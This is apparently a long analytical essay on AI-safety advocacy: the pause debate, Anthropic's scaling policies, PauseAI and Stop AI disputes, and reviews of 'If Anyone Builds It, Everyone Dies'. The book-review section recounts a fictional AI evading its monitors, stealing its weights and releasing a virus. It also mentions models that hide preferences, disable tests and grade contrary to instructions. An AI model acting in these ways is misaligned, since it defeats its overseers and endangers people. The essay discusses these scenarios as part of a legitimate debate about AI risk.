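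Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, argued in the debate that public advocacy works. She thought strong demands from outsiders could help insiders negotiate for something more modest, that "pause AI" was a clear request and hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, and that companies should have to show that their products are safe. The researcher agreed with her about the burden of proof, and agreed that a public campaign would have to ask for some kind of pause, but thought Elmore badly underestimated people's ability to misunderstand a message. The researcher also found the existing campaigns demoralising, because they drew attention with overconfident claims and then used that attention to say that alignment work wasn't helping.

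A month later another moderate made a more tactical objection. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compared the pause movement unfavourably with people who block new housing, who seldom say they are against houses. They ask for affordable, attractive houses that don't destroy wildlife habitats. These demands are hard to argue with, and if no developer can meet them, nothing gets built. An English countryside charity used this approach in the 1940s to help shape a planning system that still grants permission sparingly. Clare disagreed with the campaigners about housing but thought AI safety advocates should copy their tactics. Advocates could demand independent audits, public risk reports and compensation for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and insist that companies not release models they can't prove safe.

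Several readers doubted that softer wording would help. Campaigners against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had opposed the technology outright and had often won. Extinction Rebellion had demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and one reader credited such demands with making the official 2050 target seem moderate. However, the British government had asked its climate advisers about a net-zero target before the group's first large protests, which weakens the example. A survey team reported in the thread that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 percent would oppose it, while 70 percent wanted AI regulated.

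The most damaging reply was that Clare's proposal amounted to a pause. If nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe, as Clare seemed to accept, then requiring proof means stopping. Someone who recommends the requirement because it sounds milder than a pause is in an awkward position when a politician asks what it would do in practice.

### One threshold and its safeguard

In the same month as the debate, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, which amounts to a conditional pause that a company imposes on itself. Holden Karnofsky had developed the idea that year with METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Such a policy links each dangerous ability to the protections a company must have before continuing.

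Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, is the best example because the company has reached it. A model needs ASL-3 protection if it could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then has to guard against misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, it runs classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Classifiers are useless if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and runs the model elsewhere. The 2023 policy therefore required enough security that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and even states could not do so "without significant expense". If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

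In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It did not have to pause, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it put the safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy. He wrote that many departments had to cooperate, and a public goal made it hard for any of them to put the work off. Karnofsky is not a neutral source, but his account is believable.

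### The quarrel over responsible scaling

The leading defenders of responsible scaling policies accepted much of the case for a pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would already be a global, legally enforced pause on new chips and better algorithms as well as larger models, and that it might reasonably last for decades. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano thought pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world. Both backed scaling policies because they did not expect governments to agree to such a pause.

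Karnofsky worried that a partial pause could backfire. Researchers might move to countries that hadn't paused, and if a ban covered training runs but not chips, progress could be extraordinarily fast once it ended. He hoped scaling policies would also appeal to people who thought the danger was remote or manageable, or who cared more about keeping the United States ahead, and so create a broad consensus that some conditions would justify stopping. He disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. One reader largely agreed with the first half of his post and wondered how much that interest explained the second half.

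Christiano estimated that very good policies, if companies really carried them out, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. He said people could fairly complain that private companies imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction were not being "responsible". He didn't regard voluntary policies as a substitute for law, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder.

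Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of when it should end, and so should campaign to put that condition into scaling policies. Under his plan, companies would make commitments, governments would turn them into law, and scientists would learn to inspect a model's inner workings well enough to tell whether it was deceiving them. Until scientists could do this, the rules would block any model that might be able to seize power. Hubinger listed as an advantage that the strictest conditions applied only to future models, since companies and governments are more willing to give up future gains than present ones.

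Critics objected to the policies on several grounds. One who had worked on AI standards argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that they did not state how much risk was acceptable. American regulators, by comparison, require a nuclear reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic had listed abilities to test for, but had not said what chance of mass death it would tolerate once a model had them, or why it had set the thresholds there. The critic informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction, and their estimates ran as high as 5 percent. Companies have now run such systems for more than a year without disaster, but that is only slight evidence against a 5 percent estimate.

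The same critic objected to what *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* calls the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a company might continue past its own limits if less careful rivals were rushing ahead and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The critic pointed out that any company could use the clause, because every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow version, for an "extreme emergency".

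Others thought the policies were dangerous because they were reassuring. Someone replying to Christiano called them regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would write its own rules and the public would feel protected while companies continued scaling. Some critics also argued that supporters who privately believed a sane world would stop AI development had a duty to say so loudly instead of promoting something weaker. This was unfair to Karnofsky and Christiano, who had said this in print, but it was a stronger criticism of the message that reached officials, who would mostly hear about the policies themselves. Hubinger told a critic that he was not claiming scaling policies were all anyone needed, and that he was happy to see people pushing for stronger measures.

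They also argued about whether Anthropic had really promised to pause. A critic said the policy didn't make clear when the company would stop, and Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such takes "exceedingly lazy".

### What happened to the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the research group GovAI, explain that the policy is no longer worded as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It now presents the harder measures, such as security against theft by states, as recommendations for the whole industry, which it will adopt if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises regular public reports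 on risk and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic's three reasons were that its tests had not produced clear answers, governments had moved slowly, and no company could by itself meet the requirements for the most capable models. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

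Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, called this gap the "grey zone" and expected Anthropic to stay in it for a long time. He thought that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. He also wrote that the old policy had distorted the company's judgement. Staff were under enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because Anthropic would otherwise have to stop or slow down while its rivals continued. He did not think they had made any unreasonable calls.

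This is a good argument against the old policy, but critics had already made much of the same argument in 2023. Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal and that the escape clauses had always been there. What he wrote at the time supports both claims. But he admitted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees using that image more than a dozen times and telling him to hold the company to its commitment. He argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

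Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked people to notice that his cynicism kept proving right. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to give him credit but asked where he had said so in advance. The change alarmed Williams and Freund at first, but they came around to it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

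The change was a serious setback for people who had backed the conditional route. Hubinger had counted on companies being willing to promise future sacrifices, but such promises are easy to make when the date is distant and harder to keep as it approaches, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the harder thresholds. His plan also needed governments to step in. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish one, but Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law that would make anyone pause. Hubinger now wrote that people should put less weight on his old plan, because it had depended on regulation that had become extremely unlikely. Another participant told one of the policies' early critics that the critic's view had "aged better than mine".

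Karnofsky agreed that political will had fallen well short of his hopes, but he thought this counted even more against the people who had demanded an immediate pause, because he had seen roughly no appetite for limiting the size of training runs. The critic replied that support for slowing AI was about as low as he had expected. They were judging the two strategies against different expectations, and neither could test whether more people would have listened if the other side had given way in 2023.

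The conditional pause proposed in the Forum debate was also a legal requirement, which would have bound a company's domestic competitors too. Anthropic's retreat therefore does not refute it, although regulators would have the same trouble interpreting the tests. If the tests were inconclusive, a developer could carry on if regulators had to show that its model was dangerous, but would have to stop if it had to show that the model was safe, as both Elmore and Clare wanted. In 2023 the two sides argued mostly about when a pause should begin, but the burden of proof, on which several of them already agreed, may have been the more important question.

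## PauseAI, Stop AI and John Sherman: exclusions from safety groups

The 2023 arguments were about proposals, and the people who lost them mostly kept arguing on the same forums. In later disputes, two activists left PauseAI after it refused to let them break the law, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dropped its new spokesman over something he had said before it hired him.

### PauseAI's rule against breaking the law

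Holly Elmore, who had defended public protest in the 2023 Forum debate, leads PauseAI US. It is separate from the international PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. Many safety researchers think of PauseAI as radical, and Buck Shlegeris used it as one of his examples. It is cautious compared with other protest movements. It mostly holds small demonstrations outside company offices and rejects illegal tactics. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) reports Elmore's explanation that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that nobody will associate it with extreme views.

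The rule excludes much more than violence. It also bars people from sitting in a company's doorway until the police carry them away, a tactic that hurts nobody and was used by movements that most people now admire. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use it against AI companies and founded Stop AI in 2024.

Accounts of how Kirchner and Reichstadter left PauseAI differ. PauseAI's version, in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, is that its leadership did not allow them "to do illegal direct actions", so they founded Stop AI. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Morgan (2026), who profiled Reichstadter for the online magazine UnHerd, mentions no expulsion and writes that the two men met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, and that this led to the new group. All three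 accounts give the same cause, and they can all be true if Elmore expelled two people who were already leaving.

Reichstadter had used these methods for other causes. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Florida mayor's office, and he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He had been a jeweller for twenty years. Kirchner was a former electrical technician who delivered food for DoorDash, and he stayed in a homeless shelter for four months after moving to San Francisco.

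Stop AI copied the climate campaigners of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Its website argued that non-violent movements can win quickly "when a large enough group of people" cooperate. Stop AI was never large, and at one point had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, according to *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has criticised the movement for years.

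### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. An early proposal, since deleted, would have banned neural networks trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power and punished violations with life in prison. The group's original website warned of doom from models trained with a hundredth of that amount. Weiss-Blatt notes in Techdirt that developers have now trained dozens of models above the proposed limit, and that the group quietly dropped the prediction.

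In September 2024 Stop AI members blocked the road in front of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and later the entrance, which they blocked again in October. On 22 February 2025 they barricaded the front doors. Police cut through the lock and chains and arrested three people for trespassing, including Reichstadter.

Stop AI was just as hostile to other people who worried about AI. In the same month, one of its protesters climbed onto the stage at Effective Altruism Global, called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer, and then insulted the audience. Shah runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. In April another protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signatories of the extinction statement. Online, Stop AI attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky and CAIS, and called the head of the company behind LessWrong a "pro-extinction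 murderer". Moderates had good reasons to avoid Stop AI, but the group had already rejected them, and had done so more loudly.

Breaking the law led to a trial for Stop AI, an opportunity that PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking gives up. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena, which made national headlines. The defendants wanted a jury to consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

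Kirchner's reasons for accepting jail were more worrying. In October 2024 he told a podcast that criminal records didn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". That reasoning would justify much worse than a sit-in, because no prison sentence matters to someone who expects to die before serving it. Someone who thinks this way needs another reason to stay peaceful, such as a moral rule against violence or a belief that violence would fail. Stop AI officially had the moral rule. But Weiss-Blatt also quotes a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". The statement is conditional, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy that, according to Weiss-Blatt, forbids "even joking about violence".

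### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

By the autumn of 2025 the founders had lost control of their group. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, but Stop AI has since said that it removed him. That autumn the group elected a new leader, Matthew "Yakko" Hall, who thought people shut down when a message is too frightening. Stop AI began to talk about issues besides extinction. Kirchner apparently thought the group was abandoning its radical message, and stormed out of a planning session in November.

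Most of what the public knows about the following days comes from a statement by Stop AI and remains an allegation. The group said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds. Goldman identifies the member as Hall. Stop AI also said that Kirchner had made statements "renouncing nonviolence", and that the member feared he might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. The group kept the money from him, told the police and expelled him. Members met him later that day, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly.

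On the morning of Friday 21 November, Kirchner's home in West Oakland was unlocked and empty, and he had left his laptop and phone behind. Stop AI warned security staff at the big AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to an internal alert at OpenAI, a Stop AI activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Managers told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company logo, although the security team said it saw no sign of an active threat. Kirchner missed a court appearance over the blockades that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

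Reports of the alleged threat differ. The San Francisco Standard reported in December that callers had told police Kirchner threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and the police warned that he might be armed. Stop AI had said it knew of no specific threat, and that when its members last spoke to him they did not believe he had a weapon or the means to get one. According to Transformer's summary, the group's statement said that the assaulted member had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. In fact, the statement mentions only the money and the victim's fear of what he might do with it. Kirchner has not been able to give his side, and was still missing when Goldman's article appeared in mid-April 2026.

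Stop AI disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms", but in a separate tweet it told him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. The group had to condemn what he had allegedly done, but it also had good reason to offer a frightened and possibly dangerous man a way back. Like PauseAI a year or so earlier, Stop AI expelled someone for crossing a line, but this time the line was violence.

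PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI named. Both claims can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI was founded. PauseAI's strongest evidence of its distance from Stop AI was that it had split with two committed volunteers over tactics before anybody alleged violence. The split drew no public attention, so it is less likely to have been for appearances than a condemnation issued on the day an activist makes the news.

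The split from Stop AI gave PauseAI only limited protection. Two commenters on Transformer's guide were upset that it had called their group, PauseAI, "anti-AI", and Transformer changed the article. When a man who had posted on PauseAI's open chat server allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home in April 2026, reporters asked about PauseAI and Stop AI together. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, saying that the group exists to offer "a peaceful, democratic path".

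In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt blames the message of imminent doom. She thinks it can convince a vulnerable listener that anything is justified, and that a rule about tactics then comes too late. Her argument would implicate PauseAI too. Kirchner's remark about criminal records gives it some support. But he broke with Stop AI after quarrels about money and leadership, while the group was softening its message, and one man's crisis can't show how much the message contributed. It also can't show whether PauseAI would have restrained him by keeping him, or whether the lockdown would have involved a PauseAI organiser instead.

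Elmore is strict about the law but not moderate in other respects. In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, an interview on his podcast about AI risk, Shapira discusses with her her quarrels with Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and Shapira himself. He asks whether she is alienating allies for little benefit or is the moral conscience that AI safety needs.

### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

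Kirchner dismissed his criminal record on *For Humanity*, a podcast that John Sherman, an award-winning journalist, had started in late 2023 after reading about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired Sherman in May 2025. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, named him the organisation's national spokesman and said that his podcast had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. He was to create a network of new shows and use humour and parental instinct to reach people who never read policy papers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said the organisation was "thrilled".

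CAIS knew when it hired Sherman that he was blunt. In the same announcement, he said that extinction from AI meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". He added that building such machines "needs to stop", which goes well beyond the one-sentence statement CAIS had organised two years before.

CAIS soon dropped Sherman over an earlier remark. According to Transformer, he had said that the "proper reaction" to the risks was to burn down AI labs. In *dirk's quick takes*, Effective Altruism Forum user dirk wrote that Sherman had said members of the public would try to destroy the labs if they understood how great the danger was. That would be only a prediction, and could even be a warning. But "proper" implies approval, so if Transformer quoted him accurately, dirk's paraphrase is too kind. Perhaps Sherman was trying to describe the stakes vividly. One commenter found the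 remark understandable in context, but nobody in the discussion quoted any context showing that he didn't approve.

It is also unclear who first publicised the remark. The Forum user learned of the dismissal from a tweet by Shapira, and a commenter said that CAIS had acted on a compilation of clips from Sherman's show. Neither Transformer nor anyone in the discussion identifies who made the compilation. CAIS commented on the departure in a tweet, and Transformer describes the departure as "parting ways". After rereading the tweet, one commenter concluded that CAIS either was giving in to public pressure or hadn't realised that Sherman said such things, which it considered a reason to fire him. The commenter thought both possibilities looked bad.

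The second explanation is believable, because 18 months of podcasts is a lot of material. It is still embarrassing, since CAIS hired him for his podcast. Another commenter said that an organisation prepared to fire him for this should not have hired him.

The user who started the discussion thought CAIS should have stood by Sherman. The user argued that the movement should care about truth rather than status, and that giving in was bad public relations because it suggested the critics had a point. But if Sherman had approved of arson, the critics did have a point. He would also have given interviews as a national spokesman, and any interviewer could have started by asking about his remark on the labs. CAIS would then have had to deny supporting arson, much as moderates had to bring up airstrikes in order to deny supporting them, but in this case its own employee had made the remark.

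Others defended CAIS as useful. One commenter suspected the dismissal was a mistake but described CAIS as one of perhaps two organisations that pushed for AI legislation, cared openly about extinction and were respectable enough for big donors. Another thought people needed to say the sort of thing Sherman had said, but maybe not while working for a group that has to build alliances.

In the angriest exchange, a commenter called Sherman's remarks "perilously close to an incitement to violence" and blamed ideas from the AI alignment community, in part, for as many as six killings. An opponent replied that American law treats speech as incitement only if it calls for violence in the near future, and that Sherman had not called for violence at all. The opponent was right about the law, but that standard only limits what the government may punish, and an employer can reasonably ask more of its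 spokesman. The first commenter was worried about the most unstable person in the audience, who may not notice that Sherman's remark was conditional. On 22 November 2025, the day after the OpenAI lockdown, the commenter added a note saying the warning had proved more prescient than expected. The lockdown suggests that such a person may have been listening, since Kirchner had been a guest on the show, but there is no evidence that Sherman's remark influenced him.

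Sherman went back to broadcasting. He founded GuardRailNow, a nonprofit whose AI Risk Network makes podcasts and videos about extinction for the general public. Transformer reported in November 2025 that he had launched an organisation with this aim. The network's donation appeal, *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before it's too late*, lists $160,000 from CAIS, about four-fifths of all the money the network had received. The appeal gives no date for the payment, which may have been support for the planned shows, a parting settlement or something else.

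In June 2026 CAIS appointed Rochelle Nadhiri as head of public engagement. She had run communications at Robinhood, a share-trading app, and managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. According to the Center for AI Safety (2026), her job is to turn safety research into narratives that reach people outside the technical community. She called AI safety "a concrete challenge impacting real institutions, real policy decisions, and real lives". The announcement does not mention extinction. Her background is very different from Sherman's, but CAIS had other reasons to want a corporate communicator, since it had just launched an institute focused on national security.

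### Lawbreaking and past speech

PauseAI treated Kirchner and Reichstadter more fairly than CAIS treated Sherman. They knew what PauseAI's rule forbade and could have stayed by obeying it, while Sherman lost his job over a remark he had made before CAIS hired him. CAIS does not seem to have warned him that he would lose his job over such a remark, and it had praised the show on which he made it.

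PauseAI and CAIS were choosing people for different purposes. PauseAI needs volunteers who behave well at its protests, and it can overlook much of what they said in the past. CAIS had asked John Sherman to speak for it to the whole country, so his past statements were bound to cause it problems. It should have looked for them before announcing him.

PauseAI's rule is also easier to apply, because an organiser can usually tell whether a planned protest is legal, but it isn't a good measure of danger. It excludes a person who sits peacefully in a doorway, and by itself it would admit a law-abiding person who says the labs deserve to burn, which is why PauseAI needs its separate ban on joking about violence. A rule about speech comes closer to what people fear, but someone has to interpret the speech, and Sherman's critics and defenders disagreed about whether he had approved of arson or predicted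 it.

When Kirchner disappeared, Sherman in turn had to distance himself from him. Sherman publicly begged Kirchner not to use violence, saying that it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". He then deleted the episode in which Kirchner had talked about going to jail. A documentary Sherman had made with Stop AI, which had about 60,000 views, was also gone from his channels. Weiss-Blatt had already saved copies of both.

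## How safety researchers received If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

On 16 September 2025, a few months after CAIS parted with Sherman, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted to bring MIRI's case to the general public, and they kept the book to 233 pages and answered further objections on a website. Most reviewers who worked on AI safety, or wrote about it sympathetically, agreed that rushing to build a superintelligence would be dangerous. Most also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had not proved the claim in the title. The reviewers disagreed about whether to recommend the book anyway.

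### The argument in four premises

The title leaves out a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence using anything like today's techniques and today's understanding of AI. They don't predict when that will happen. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can inspect a system and tell what it will do.
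2. The system ends up with goals that differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would win a conflict with humanity.
4. Nobody gets a second try, because the first failure with a real superintelligence kills everyone.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and national security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) explains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't predict its behaviour from its DNA.

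If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses evolution as its main argument for expecting AI to have the wrong goals. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it did so by giving them appetites, such as a taste for sugar and an interest in sex, that usually led to survival and children. Once people were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. The book's AI example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users chatting. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes what a superintelligent Mink might do. In the simplest version, it cages people and makes them chat all day. If its tastes come out slightly differently, it prefers artificial chat partners and has no use for people. Or it may prefer strings of nonsense that happen to trigger whatever inside it registers a good chat, much as opioids trigger pleasure in humans. While Mink is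 weak, it hides these preferences because good behaviour keeps its makers happy.

To show that humanity would lose, the authors imagine a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. They also spend three chapters on the story of Sable, an AI whose makers run it on all their chips for 16 hours to solve mathematics problems. Sable finds a way of thinking that its monitors don't recognise, steals a copy of itself and funds itself by hacking cryptocurrency. It then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives people cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give Sable more and more computing power until it no longer needs them.

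*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses three kinds of engineering to explain why the first attempt to control a superintelligence would fail. Engineers often find a space probe's faults only after launch, when they can no longer reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker looking for a case its designers missed. The book argues that a superintelligence would combine all three problems and would itself be the attacker.

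Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes extinction nearly certain. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI.

### The ban and its enforcement

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. An international authority would monitor any cluster larger than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Eight such chips cost over $200,000 but are a tiny fraction of what a leading company uses. Publishing research that makes AI more efficient would be illegal, since better methods would eventually let people train a dangerous system on a few chips. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades. They tentatively suggest using the time to make some humans more intelligent and having them work on alignment.

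Yudkowsky and Soares also make a smaller request, which many readers missed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out in his review that they ask unconvinced governments to at least build the ability to halt AI later. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be inadequate but worth doing.

The book's proposed enforcement has hardly changed since Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, which said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In Alexander's summary of the book, countries would use the normal methods of arms control, then military strikes if nothing else worked. They would strike even if the rogue state threatened nuclear war, because they would refuse to give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky had taken that position in 2023, but mostly in later clarifications on Twitter, while the book includes it in the proposal itself. The book justifies it by saying that data centers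 are more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which is close to the op-ed's view that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing nuclear war.

The biggest changes include a definite limit on chips, an expected duration and a ban on some research, all of which are in the book. In 2023 Yudkowsky was ready to drop an exemption for biology as soon as it got complicated, but MIRI's side now talks about supervised exceptions for medical AI and letting people keep the chatbots they already have.

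Sympathetic reviewers wished Yudkowsky and Soares had described the strikes less dramatically. Alexander would have said only that they would follow the standard arms control playbook, because hostile critics love to quote the part about bombing. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, thought they had described their policies in "the most shocking way possible" and should have explained that military force stands behind all international agreements. His claim about agreements is an exaggeration, since the only penalty for breaking many of them is embarrassment. But Yudkowsky had spent two years watching opponents use one sentence from his op-ed, so he and Soares must have known that critics would use this passage the same way. Alexander attributed their choice to a habit of brutal honesty.

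### Whether the goals would be wrong

Hardly any reviewer claimed that engineers can read an AI's goals from its numbers. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, asked what follows from the fact that they can't. She recalled that in 2006 Yudkowsky had assumed programmers would write AIs by hand, and had still concluded that the AIs' values would go wrong. If he reached the same conclusion from the opposite assumption, it can't rest on the fact that engineers now grow AIs.

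Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He argues that in 2006 the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a process that would find them, and that today nobody knows how to train them into an AI. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the point about growing AIs less important than the book suggests, because it becomes one example of a difficulty that would affect any method. The argument then depends on whether that general difficulty is real.

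Collier also suspected that growing AIs might help, because they learn from human writing and could absorb human values. The book's example of alien behaviour is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up Roose's marriage in 2023. Collier thought Sydney had acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is very human, and that companies had since made such hostility rare. Harms replied that chatbots still feed people's delusions, that one had called itself MechaHitler, and that coding models quietly switch off the tests they are supposed to pass. He offered to bet that researchers did not consider the problem solved. He would surely win, but Collier had not said it was solved. She agreed that present methods might not work on future systems, and complained that the book left those methods out.

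Several critics attacked the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, objected that researchers can test a model in many different situations before using it. Kraus added that evolution had no engineer to watch it, pause it and correct its mistakes. Another reviewer noted that evolution rewarded having children but never wanting to have them for their own sake, while AI developers are trying to train the motive itself.

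Rob Bensinger of MIRI therefore restated the book's argument without the evolution analogy. He argued that training for success produces a tangle of internal drives that happen to balance out in training, that existing models already show signs of this, and that the companies' fixes treat only the symptoms. For instance, a safeguard that took a lot of work can fail as soon as the user switches to Portuguese. This version is better than the evolution story because researchers can test it on real systems, but it shows only that training is unreliable. The book's argument depends on the stronger claim that training will almost always produce goals that are fatal to humans.

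MacAskill thought that even an AI with bad goals might be safe if it disliked risk and kept its promises, because it could prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that a superintelligence would be settling for a pitiful deal. A bigger problem is that making an AI cautious and honest is itself a large part of the alignment problem, which developers don't know how to solve. It may be easier than giving the AI all of human morality, so the idea deserves some research.

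Kelsey Piper identified the most important gap in the book's argument in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* She thought the authors had assumed, without much argument, that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. Most intelligent people who disagree with Yudkowsky, she wrote, are imagining a much better ChatGPT, not an evil machine that they will outwit. However, she noted that companies are spending billions on agents that act independently, because customers want AI employees. So the gap matters less for predicting what companies will do than for working out what a careful government might allow.

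Changing Lanes' *Book Review* similarly objected that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer disclosed newer evidence against this objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when they learned that a bad grade would get the writer "punished", but only 3 percent of the time when a good grade would. This is some evidence that models can have preferences nobody asked for. But the preference looks like mercy, which fits the idea that AIs' goals will be alien no better than it fits Collier's suggestion that they may absorb human motives.

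### Whether it would win

Piper accepted the claim that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and she had a better argument for it than the cavalry example. She compared humans to small children planning to steal cookies. Children try to deceive one parent about what the other said, not knowing that parents text each other, and they are amazed when a parent works out what happened from the superglue on the floor. They can exploit a parent's inattention, but they don't know enough to make a plan that would work. She also doubted that people would follow a good plan if they had one, since they already run code from AI systems on their own computers without reading it.

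Other reviewers asked how intelligent an AI would have to be to take over the world. Kraus pointed out that each obstacle in the Sable story is a chance to stop the AI. Companies could use cheap models to read everything a stronger model writes, and they could protect the stronger model's weights better. Biology laboratories could improve their security. Inventing new weapons might take many slow experiments, however intelligent the AI. Collier, replying to Harms in the comments, said the biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could skip those experiments. She thought there could be a wide range of abilities at which AIs outperform human experts but still can't take over the world, and that people's choices would matter a lot while AIs were in that range.

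This is a good objection to the book's certainty but not to its warning. If a superintelligence is by definition able to overpower everyone, the premise is true but tells us little about the first AIs that are merely better than experts. Kraus's safeguards could make that intermediate period safer, but only if companies use them and they work. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face shows that safeguards don't always work, though people did eventually discover the hack, which gave everyone a warning that the characters in the Sable story never get.

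Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, argued that the Sable story depends on one improbable event after another. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story always has other plans to fall back on, so it can fail at some steps and still win. He is right, because any one detailed story is improbable, and the relevant probability is the total for all the stories with the same ending.

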